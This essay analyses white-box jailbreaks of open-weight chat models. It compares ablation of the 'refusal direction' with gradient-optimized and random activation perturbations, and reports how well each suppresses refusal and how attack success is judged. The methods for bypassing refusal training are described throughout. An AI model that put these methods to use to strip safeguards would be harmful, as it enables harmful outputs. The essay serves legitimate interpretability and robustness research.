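# Do optimized hidden-state jailbreaks find more than the refusal direction?

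## Fixed vectors and optimized perturbations: what is being compared

A jailbreak is a way to get a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In most jailbreaks, the attacker rewords the request or appends text to it until the model complies. Someone with a copy of the model can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and reply.

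Researchers have two main ways of choosing such a change. They can average the activations over contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and use the difference between the averages as a fixed vector. Or they can use gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, to adjust the activations in small steps until the model's output moves toward a reply they have specified. The success of fixed vectors suggests that a single direction inside the model determines whether it refuses. If optimization finds something else, that explanation is incomplete, and a defense that protects only the single direction may leave other ways to bypass refusal.

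### Refusal training and the residual stream

Developers make a chat model in two broad stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no habit of declining requests. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones, usually with a stock apology. The model mostly keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) interprets earlier literature as suggesting that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them.

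A transformer, the standard design for these models, represents each token of the text as a vector of d numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, d is 4,096. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer works on the sum from the earlier layers, a vector that someone adds to the stream midway reaches all the later layers as if the model had computed it.

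Acting on the stream requires white-box access, the ability to read and alter the model's weights and activations. People who use a model through a company's interface can only send it text. Open-weight models allow white-box access because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run the models on their own hardware.

### The refusal direction

The debate begins with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). According to the group's April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they first looked for a refusal circuit, a set of individual neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between token positions), but found only its rough outlines. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, that many different harmful requests all switch on one intermediate feature and the model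 refuses once that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

To find a candidate, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction in the chat format. Writing h(x) for the activation on prompt x, at a given layer and position, the difference in means is

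$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{harmful}}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \mathbf{h}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{harmless}}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} \mathbf{h}(x).$$

Each combination of layer and position gives one such vector, so the largest models have hundreds of candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested them all on a small validation set and kept one per model. They looked for a vector whose removal suppressed refusal and barely changed replies to harmless prompts, and whose addition induced refusal. This process uses no gradient descent, but it does use the model's output, so the choice of vector depends partly on the behavior it controls.

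Two operations use the vector. Let r̂ be r divided by its own length, so that it has length 1. Directional ablation removes from an activation its component along r̂:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}).$$

The product in brackets is a single number, the extent of h along r̂, and ablation sets it to zero whatever it was before. Activation addition moves the activation by a fixed amount:

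$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}.$$

A positive α should make the model refuse more, and a negative α (subtraction) should make it refuse less. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token position, so that the model could never represent it, but they added the vector only at the layer it came from.

The experiments covered 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Ablation reduced refusal in all 13 models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. Addition made models refuse harmless requests. When asked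 for the benefits of yoga, a Gemma model with the vector added replied that such information could be dangerous.

Ablation's side effects were small by most measures. Arditi and colleagues made ablation permanent with a weight edit that they prove equivalent, and scores on general benchmarks were nearly unchanged in most models. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped in every model. The modified Llama 3 could still recite a refusal sentence when asked, which suggests that ablation acts on something more abstract than the words of a refusal.

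Their paper already makes a first comparison between the weight edit and an optimized attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a string of text to append to each prompt. On 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen answered 79.2% with the edit and 79.5% with GCG. GCG did better on Llama 2, by 34.5% to 22.6% on the 7-billion version and by 36.0% to 4.4% on the 70-billion version. The Llama figures support only limited conclusions, because GCG changes text while the edit changes weights, and because the edit's result on the smaller Llama 2 rose from 22.6% to 79.9% without the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

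Their experiment on a small Qwen model is more informative. They appended one optimized string that worked on many prompts. Harmful requests normally produce activations that point strongly along the refusal direction. With the string appended, the activations looked much like those of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. This optimized string therefore worked, at least in part, by suppressing the same direction, though they stress that they studied only one string on one model.

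They also caution that the result may not carry over to untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. They say their method for extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available, and they ask readers to treat the work as an existence proof. They make no claim about what the direction means. It could represent "harm" or "danger", or it could have no meaning that a person could name.

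Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, in the sense that removing it stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. This shows that one such direction exists, but it doesn't rule out others, which is what the later argument is about. All their candidates were differences in means, so their search could not have found a direction that averaging fails to reveal. Other researchers have since trained refusal directions by gradient descent.

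### Contrastive steering vectors

The refusal direction belongs to an older family of tools called steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to activations to change a model's behavior. A steering vector is contrastive when it is computed from opposed examples. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that methods for computing contrastive vectors differ mainly in how many examples they use and where they read the activations. The earliest method, Activation Addition, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another. A single pair gives a noisy vector because the two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one.

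Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs to reduce that noise. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end, one for the behavior they wanted and one for its opposite. Their vector is

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}(x_i^{+}) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^{-})\right),$$

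with the activations taken at the answer letter. An average of differences equals the difference of the averages, so the arithmetic is the same as for the refusal direction. What changes is the data. Here the two texts in a pair differ by one letter, and the contrast is between giving a refusing answer and giving a compliant one. Arditi and colleagues compared unrelated instructions, harmful against harmless, before the model had answered anything.

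The vectors are also used differently. Panickssery and colleagues wanted to strengthen or weaken seven behaviors, among them sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. They added the vector, with a positive or negative multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt but not in the prompt itself. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding their refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. According to Arditi and colleagues, this kind of vector controls refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in longer free-form replies. (Nina Panickssery is an author of both papers.) Anyone comparing optimization with "the" fixed vector therefore has to specify which one, since two vectors from the same formula can behave quite differently.

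### Optimized perturbations, universal and per-prompt

An optimized perturbation starts from the desired output and works backward. The researcher picks a target reply y, measures with a loss function how improbable the model finds it, and repeatedly changes the activations in whatever way lowers the loss, with the weights frozen. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, gave a clear early version for input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They distinguish two problems, which carry over directly to the residual stream. In the universal problem, one perturbation δ has to serve for all N prompts:

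$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here F is the model's output on prompt x with the perturbation in place, and L is the loss. In the per-prompt problem, every prompt gets a perturbation of its own:

$$\min_{\delta_i}\;\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\quad\text{separately for each } i.$$

The word "universal" comes from text attacks. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it for a string of characters that would make a model respond affirmatively to any instruction placed before it.

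For each training prompt, Sheshadri and colleagues optimize a separate change to the residual stream at every token of the prompt, at several layers at once, under a cap on its size. These per-prompt perturbations are one half of latent adversarial training, a defense that fine-tunes a model to behave safely while its hidden activations are perturbed to make it misbehave.

The two kinds of perturbation differ greatly in how many numbers the optimizer can choose. For a single-vector universal perturbation, it chooses d numbers in total. For a per-prompt perturbation at a single layer, it chooses d numbers for every token and does so again for each prompt. The counts below assume d = 4,096 and 100 prompts of 20 tokens each.

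| Change to the activations | Numbers fitted per prompt | Numbers fitted for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | none | none (one choice among candidates) |
| Universal perturbation, one vector | shared | 4,096 |
| Per-prompt perturbation, one layer | 81,920 | 8,192,000 |

Perturbing several layers multiplies the last row again. With so much freedom to produce one reply, an optimizer may not need to change the model's decision about refusing, since it could in principle push the target's wording more or less directly into the residual stream. A universal vector has much less room to do this because it has to work on prompts with different targets. The extra freedom makes per-prompt perturbations a more powerful attack but weaker evidence about how a model represents refusal.

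A universal attack can do worse when given more freedom. When Schwinn and colleagues let theirs span more token positions, its success rate on one model, Vicuna, fell from 87.1% to 71.2%.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An optimized perturbation might make a model answer more harmful requests than the refusal direction does because it points in a better direction. But the two interventions may also differ in other ways, any of which could explain the gap.

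One difference is the operation applied to the hidden state. On Llama 3, Arditi and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction r and subtracting it removed refusal equally well, with 1% of replies containing a refusal phrase either way. But the model's average prediction error on its own ordinary replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. Activations on harmless prompts already have only a small component along r, so subtracting r pushes them far outside their normal range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes the same weakness in terms of addition, which doesn't account for how much of the behavior is already present, so the effect of a given dose varies. Most optimized perturbations are additions, so comparing them with ablation mixes the effect of the operation with the effect of the direction.

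The methods also have to intervene at the same layers and tokens. Directional ablation, as Arditi and colleagues practice it, intervenes at every layer and every token position, including the tokens the model generates in its reply. An optimizer restricted to the prompt's tokens at one layer intervenes in far fewer places, while one that works at several layers has more opportunities to intervene than a vector added once.

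The comparison also depends on the size of the change, normally measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A long vector in a mediocre direction can have a larger effect than a short one in a good direction. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on size because they wanted the worst case, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues limit it at each layer. Two precautions from the steering literature apply here. *Steering Awareness* (2025) rescales all vectors to the same norm before comparing ways of extracting them. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matched norm as controls and fixes the layer, position and strength before testing. Sizes are harder to match for ablation, because it removes each activation's component along r̂, and the size of that component varies.

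An optimized perturbation is also limited by the quality of its target reply, whereas a difference in means has no target. If the loss mainly rewards an agreeable opening, the optimizer can succeed with replies that agree to the request but don't fulfill it. Both methods should be tested on requests that were not used to fit either one. Per-prompt perturbations cannot meet this condition because each one is optimized on the prompt it is tested on.

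### Cosine similarity and attack success rate

Comparisons of this kind rely on two measurements, one of geometry and one of behavior. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way, regardless of length:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The sign depends on which way the reference vector points by convention. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), it points away from refusal, so adding it suppresses refusal, and a high cosine with it is a warning sign. The paper's attack tampers with the example texts used to build a steering vector until the vector lines up with this anti-refusal direction. A per-prompt perturbation is harder to compare because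 it consists of many vectors, one per token, so the researcher has to average them or report a distribution of cosines.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as answered. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases, a classifier or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it validly. As a medical analogy, they note that nobody would declare a new treatment superior by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Similar mistakes are fairly easy to make in jailbreak research. In the experiments of Schwinn and colleagues, per-prompt attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on 68.5% of requests by one count and on 100% by another, which counted an attack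 as successful if any of several attempts during the optimization worked. The success rate of a fixed vector that gets a single attempt per request should not be compared with the second figure.

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success, even if it is harmless. Arditi and colleagues show a reply from a modified model that was asked to prove the Earth is flat and instead explained why it is round. Another reply accepted a request about explosives but then listed household ingredients, and the safety classifier rated it safe. Neither reply contained a refusal phrase. The same method can also count a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then supplies what the user asked for. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored refusal and harmfulness separately.

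Steering also makes a model sometimes answer with nonsense instead of refusing. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) used a language-model judge to sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. One vector, applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced full compliance on 2% of requests and incoherent partial answers on another 40%. A phrase list could have counted both as successes and scored the vector at around 42%. This risk of overcounting is greatest for large or heavily optimized perturbations, because they are the most likely to damage a model's fluency.

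The measured success rate of ablating the refusal direction depends heavily on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ablated the direction in two Llama models, collected each model's replies to 520 requests, and gave the same replies to eight automatic judges. The success rate ranged from 66.2% to 91.5% on Llama 2 and from 65.8% to 97.1% on Llama 3. Phrase matching gave 76.5% and 83.1%, lower than most of the other judges, probably because its list includes everyday words such as "never" that also appear in compliant replies. Phrase lists therefore don't reliably err in one direction. Wan and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so it is unknown which judge was most accurate. If different judges scored an optimized perturbation and the refusal direction, a difference of ten or twenty points between the two could come entirely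 from the judges.

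## What linear algebra predicts about the overlap

A perturbation that removes refusal but has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction may not be evidence of a second refusal mechanism. Even if a model's refusal depended on a single number, averaging and gradient descent would generally arrive at different vectors, because averaging finds how the activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ, while gradient descent finds which change to the activations most affects the output.

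### The difference in means and the readout direction

Suppose that the later layers turn an activation h into a refusal score by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold t:

$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \text{refusal if } s(\mathbf{h}) > t.$$

The weight vector w is the readout direction, the direction to which the decision to refuse is most sensitive, so a step along −w lowers the score more than any other step of the same length. Researchers compute the difference in means r from the activations alone, so r would be the same even if the later layers ignored those activations. (They use the model's replies only to choose among candidate vectors.) An optimizer instead uses the gradient of the score with respect to h, which is w regardless of what the two groups of prompts look like.

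Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe the same distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They use "pattern" for a vector that describes how a signal shows up in the measurements, and "filter" for a vector of weights that extracts the signal from them. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal never reaches the second channel. A surgeon who mistook the filter for a map of the signal could cut in the wrong place. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that, in linear models generally, the disturbance a weight vector has to cancel largely determines its direction.

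When two groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, there is a standard formula for the best linear detector. Fisher's linear discriminant maximizes the distance between the group means relative to the spread within the groups, and its solution is

$$\mathbf{w}^{*} \propto \mathbf{\Sigma}^{-1}\mathbf{r}.$$

The inverse covariance shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons and stretches those in which they vary little. The detector points along r if the spread is equal in all directions, which makes Σ a multiple of the identity matrix, or if r lies along one of the principal axes of the spread. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) applies the distinction between detector and pattern to neural networks and shows that, for a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the difference in means.

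With unequal spread, the two vectors can point in very different directions. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the group means differ only in the first channel, so r points along (1, 0), but the best weights are proportional to (1, 2), giving a cosine of 0.45. The second channel contains no information about the group, yet it gets twice the weight of the first because it helps cancel noise, which raises the correlation with the group label from 0.83 to 0.92. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a regime in which the discriminant and the difference in means are strongly correlated, and treats one as a stand-in for the other there, but whether refusal falls in that regime is an empirical question.

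A trained network also may not read a concept in the statistically best way. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained classifiers on bird photographs whose backgrounds perfectly predicted the type of bird, and penalized them for relying on a "background" direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% to 63% when that direction was the discriminant, and above 94% when it was the difference in means. They attribute this to the discriminant falling on coordinates with little noise, which lets the classifier keep using background information in the noisier ones. These were image classifiers on top of a frozen network, but the result is a reason not to equate a model's readout with the best detector.

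A weaker assumption is enough to predict some overlap. In a post on the difference in means, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, assumes only that the readout is linear and predicts the label better than a constant guess would. The readout must then have a positive inner product with r, because wᵀr equals the average score on harmful prompts minus the average score on harmless ones, and a readout that scores harmful prompts no higher on average cannot predict better than a constant guess. The theorem shows only that the overlap is positive, so a cosine of 0.05 would satisfy it as well as a cosine of 0.9.

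The post also explains that r is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know the readout, because it is the only direction along which a step moves the score the right way for every readout that meets the assumption. If the readout is known, the best step is along w. An optimizer with access to the model's gradients has that knowledge, so it should do at least as well as r per unit of length even when there is only one mechanism to find.

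### A model with two coordinates

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the refusal score is the first, so the readout is w = (1, 0). Suppose also that the model refuses when the score is above 1.1. The average harmful prompt is at (2, 1) and the average harmless prompt is at (0, −0.5), so the model refuses the first, with a score of 2, and answers the second, with a score of 0. The difference in means is (2, 1.5), which has length 2.5. Dividing by that length gives the refusal direction r̂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with w is 0.8.

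Such a model could be reading the activations as well as any linear detector can. Suppose that within each group the second coordinate rises by 0.75 on average for each unit of the first. The gap of 2 between the groups in the first coordinate then accounts for the whole gap of 1.5 in the second. The second coordinate adds no information beyond the first, so the best linear detector gives it zero weight, while the difference in means still includes it.

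Now take a third direction, v = (0.6, −0.8), which is orthogonal to r̂. For any direction u of length 1, the two operations lower the score by these amounts:

$$\text{subtracting } \alpha \text{ units: } \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{u}), \qquad \text{ablating: } (\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{u})(\mathbf{u}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}).$$

Applied to the average harmful prompt, they give the following scores.

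| Direction | Cosine with readout | One unit subtracted | Two units subtracted | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 (refuses) | 0.4 (complies) | 0.24 (complies) |
| Readout (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 (complies) | 0 (complies) | 0 (complies) |
| Orthogonal to r (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 1.4 (refuses) | 0.8 (complies) | 1.76 (refuses) |

Reaching the threshold takes 0.9 units along the readout direction and 1.125 units along the refusal direction, r̂. At a length of one unit, only the readout direction succeeds, so an experimenter might report that optimization had found a jailbreak that r̂ misses, even though the two directions differ only in efficiency.

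The orthogonal direction is more misleading. Its cosine with r̂ is exactly zero, and two units of it make the model comply, even though the example contains only one refusal mechanism. It works because it still overlaps with the readout, just as northeast is perpendicular to northwest but both lead north.

This possibility remains unless r and the readout agree very closely. If their cosine is c, the best direction orthogonal to r has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with the readout. At c = 0.8 that is 0.6, as in the example. At c = 0.95 it is still 0.31, so moving about 3.2 units along the orthogonal direction changes the readout as much as moving one unit along the readout direction. If r captures a single refusal mechanism well but imperfectly, we should therefore expect some vector orthogonal to r to suppress refusal when subtracted.

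Subtraction works with many directions because it requires only that the readout depend on the direction. Any direction with a nonzero cosine to the readout works at a large enough dose, with the sign reversed if the cosine is negative. Ablation also requires the activation to have a sizable component along the direction, and its dose can't be increased. In the example, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along v, 0.4, so ablating v lowers both average scores by 0.24 and leaves the gap of 2 unchanged. Ablating any other direction orthogonal to r also leaves the gap unchanged, since the two group means cannot differ along it.

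Ablation is the more discriminating test, but even two different directions that both work when ablated do not establish two mechanisms. The directions (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87) are orthogonal, and ablating either one brings the score just below the threshold, to 0.93 and 1.07 respectively, because each accounts for about half of the same score. An optimizer that searches for the best direction to ablate, rather than to subtract, would find another direction. For a single activation, the optimum lies halfway between the readout and the activation, and in the example ablating it lowers the score to −0.12.

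Experiments on behaviors other than refusal fit the prediction that many directions work for addition. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from seven types of prompt, across 36 datasets on an assistant's behavior and personality. Different prompt types produced clearly different directions for the same behavior, but the vectors performed about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that behavior alone cannot identify a unique vector. Anything orthogonal to the readout can be added to a steering vector without changing the score. In the example, subtracting (1, 0) and subtracting (1, 5) both leave a score of 1, although their cosine is only 0.2.

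Suppose the readout is linear. If gradient descent starts from a zero vector, every update points along the readout, and so does the final vector. If it starts from random noise, the part of the noise orthogonal to the readout stays in the vector, because the loss has no gradient in those directions. This leftover noise lowers the vector's cosine with r for a reason unrelated to refusal. A penalty on the vector's length would gradually remove it.

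### Ablation as a projection

The activations with no component along r̂ form a flat surface through the origin. This surface is a line in the two-coordinate example, would be a plane in three dimensions, and has d − 1 dimensions in a model of width d. Ablation moves every activation to the nearest point on the surface. It moves the average harmful prompt's activation 2.2 units and the average harmless prompt's only 0.3 units, in the opposite direction. Both end up at (0.24, −0.32).

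The two averages coincide afterwards because they differed only along r. Research on concept erasure aims to remove information about a label from a model's activations. According to EleutherAI, neutralizing the difference in means is necessary and sufficient for removing all the information about a two-way label that a linear classifier could use. Fel and colleagues show that projecting out the best detector instead does not achieve this. In the example, ablating the readout (1, 0) sets both scores to zero but leaves the averages at (0, 1) and (0, −0.5), so a later computation that used the second coordinate could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ablating r removes that difference as well, which is an advantage over ablating the readout, and r can be computed by averaging, without gradients.

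*LEACE* (2023) derives a closed-form alternative to orthogonal projection that erases linear information while changing the activations as little as possible. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ablation along the difference in means is a special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and vary equally and independently in all coordinates. Outside that case, ablation erases the label but also removes some unrelated variation along r.

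A projection also sets the activation's component along r to zero, whether or not zero is a natural value for the model. In the example, the harmless average has a component of −0.3, which is close enough to zero. In a real model the harmless average may be much further from zero, and *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that nothing guarantees the resulting activation is meaningful. The paper reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

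An optimized perturbation has no such constraint, because optimization sets its size as well as its direction. It can therefore succeed where directional ablation fails, even if it points exactly along the refusal direction. Suppose the model in the example refused above a score of 0.2 rather than 1.1. Ablating r̂ would leave a score of 0.24, so the model would still refuse. Subtracting 2.5 units along r̂ would move the harmful average exactly onto the harmless one, giving a score of 0, and the model would comply.

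### The cosine expected by chance

In two dimensions, randomly chosen directions often overlap heavily. In thousands of dimensions almost all of them are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine that looks negligible may still be well above chance. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 sum to 1, so in d dimensions each of them averages 1/d. The cosine between a random direction and any fixed one therefore has a typical size of

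$$|\cos| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a model of width 2,304, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions is 1/48, or 0.021. About 95% of random directions would have a cosine between −0.042 and 0.042 with a given vector. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is close to a right angle, but it is almost five times that standard deviation. It would be good evidence that two vectors are related but poor evidence that they are the same, since the shared component makes up only 1% of each vector's squared length.

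The formula assumes that no direction is more likely than any other. If two vectors lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the chance level rises to 0.1. Vectors extracted from one layer of one model could share a subspace for reasons unrelated to refusal. A more demanding baseline would be the cosines obtained by applying the same extraction method to prompts with shuffled labels, or to another behavior.

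The chance level also predicts the effect of intervening with random directions. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.021 with the readout, positive or negative, so it needs to be roughly 48 times as long as a vector along the readout to have the same effect. Where 0.9 units along the readout are enough, a typical random direction would need about 43. Ablating a random direction does almost nothing, because the effect is a product of two small overlaps. For an activation as long as the one in the example, it would change the score by about a thousandth.

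*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports a result that fits this prediction. For five traits in a Qwen and a Llama model, it tested 50 random directions orthogonal to the steering vector, one at a time. The effects were small, and the slightly elevated ones, for sentiment and politeness, were around 0.24 to 0.29 standard deviations. The paper takes this as a sign that a large family of vectors is interchangeable. The result doesn't show that every orthogonal direction is harmless, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal to the readout, but an optimizer can find the rare one that is not.

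### What nonlinear layers change

All of this assumes that the score is a fixed weighted sum. But a transformer's layers are nonlinear, so the readout direction is the gradient of the score at a particular activation. It can change from prompt to prompt, and also over the course of a long step. Suppose the score were the sum of the squared coordinates, which is still a single number. The quickest way to lower it would be along the first coordinate for an activation at (2, 0) and along the second for one at (0, 2). Per-prompt perturbations could then point in orthogonal directions even though the model made every refusal decision in the same way.

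A linear approximation may still be good for small steps. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that vectors that linear theory treats as equivalent had nearly overlapping effects across the steering strengths it tested. Braun, however, attributes the unreliability of steering vectors to behaviors that a single linear direction approximates poorly. Both could be right, since how good the approximation is may depend on the behavior and the size of the step.

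Long perturbations also have an effect that linear theory doesn't capture, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose the example had a third coordinate, which the readout ignores, and someone added 10 units along it. The length of the harmful activation would grow from 2.2 to 10.2, and after rescaling to length 1, its refusal coordinate would drop from 0.89 to 0.20. The model might stop refusing because the refusal signal had become too small. Rescaling would shrink the rest of the original activation too, so the replies would probably get worse.

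Even if two directions are orthogonal where the researcher intervenes, changing one may alter how much of the other later layers produce, because those layers are nonlinear. Researchers looking for separate mechanisms have therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction not change the other's expression at any layer.

Finally, nonlinear layers can use information that a linear eraser leaves behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that removing all linearly readable information does not make the activations independent of the label. Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2, an image model. They applied the LEACE eraser to information about the background at one layer and trained the model with the eraser in place. They then scored how well different readers ranked images by background, where 0.5 is chance and 1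 is perfect. At that layer, a newly fitted linear reader scored 0.59, but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear readers could also recover the background. The average activations for the two backgrounds had become equal, but the coordinates still varied together in different ways.

A variant of the two-coordinate example shows how an optimizer could find a universal perturbation against refusal that averaging cannot. Suppose harmful prompts have activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), harmless ones have activations at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the model refuses when the product of the coordinates exceeds 0.5. Both groups average to (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and there is no direction to ablate. But subtracting the fixed vector (1, −1) moves the harmful activations to (0, 2) and (−2, 0), where the product is zero and the model complies.

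Chat models are evidently mostly not like this, since ablating a difference in means reduces their refusals. DINOv2 could also adapt to the eraser during training, whereas the models that Arditi and colleagues tested were frozen, so their later layers could not learn to use what ablation left behind. A nonlinear trace of this kind is still one possible reason that some refusals survived ablation.

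## Random, single-example and per-prompt perturbations

If refusal depends on a single readout direction, a random vector should hardly affect it unless the vector is very long. A vector should work better the more its construction draws on the model's own behavior. Researchers have tried vectors with no information about the model, vectors built for unrelated traits, vectors optimized on one example, and perturbations computed separately for each prompt. The gain from each type to the next roughly indicates what optimization adds.

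### Random vectors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They chose each vector's direction uniformly at random and added the vector at one layer, to the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. Its length ranged from a quarter to twice that of the average activation at that layer. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful, counting incoherent or repetitive replies as safe. Without an added vector, the models complied with none of the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

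With random vectors, harmful compliance rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. In the study's first version, the range was 2% to 27%. For the full set of requests, Korznikov and colleagues used vectors between half and three quarters as long as the average activation, because longer ones began to lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Across 1,000 vectors and all 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen 2.5 7B complied 3.8% of the time. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content. People checked 100 of the replies that the judge had labeled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels. They did not check the replies labeled safe, so the true rates could be higher.

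Part of this effect may come from the vectors' length alone, since each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. A random vector is almost at right angles to the activation, so adding one 0.75 times as long as the activation reduces the original activation, and any refusal signal in it, to 80% of its former strength after rescaling. Adding one twice as long reduces it to 45%. Llama's compliance with one much-tested request did rise to 18% at that length. But length can't explain why one random vector works on a given request and another of the same length fails.

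Korznikov and colleagues also tested vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, most of which respond to one recognizable concept. These features outperformed random vectors by 1 to 4 percentage points on a single request and matched them over the full set, at 4.6%. Of 1,000 features, 817 made Llama comply with at least one request. The most effective ones represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity", and the best worked on 35 of the 100 requests.

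If these features worked by cancelling the refusal direction, they should point away from it. For the 30 most harmful features, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.027, and the values listed for the top seven lie between −0.022 and 0.024. At Llama's width of 4,096, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the top seven look like random directions in this respect. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features don't work through simple alignment with the refusal direction and probably interfere with nonlinear circuits instead. The measurement supports the first claim but is weaker evidence for the second, because a feature at right angles to the refusal direction can still overlap with the readout.

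Another of their experiments suggests that successful random vectors have something in common. A vector that worked on one category of request was barely more likely to work on another. But when the researchers averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same request, the averaged vector worked on many of the other 99. Across the models they tested, compliance was about four times as high as with single random vectors. On one Falcon model it rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, although on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen the averaged vector did worse than single vectors.

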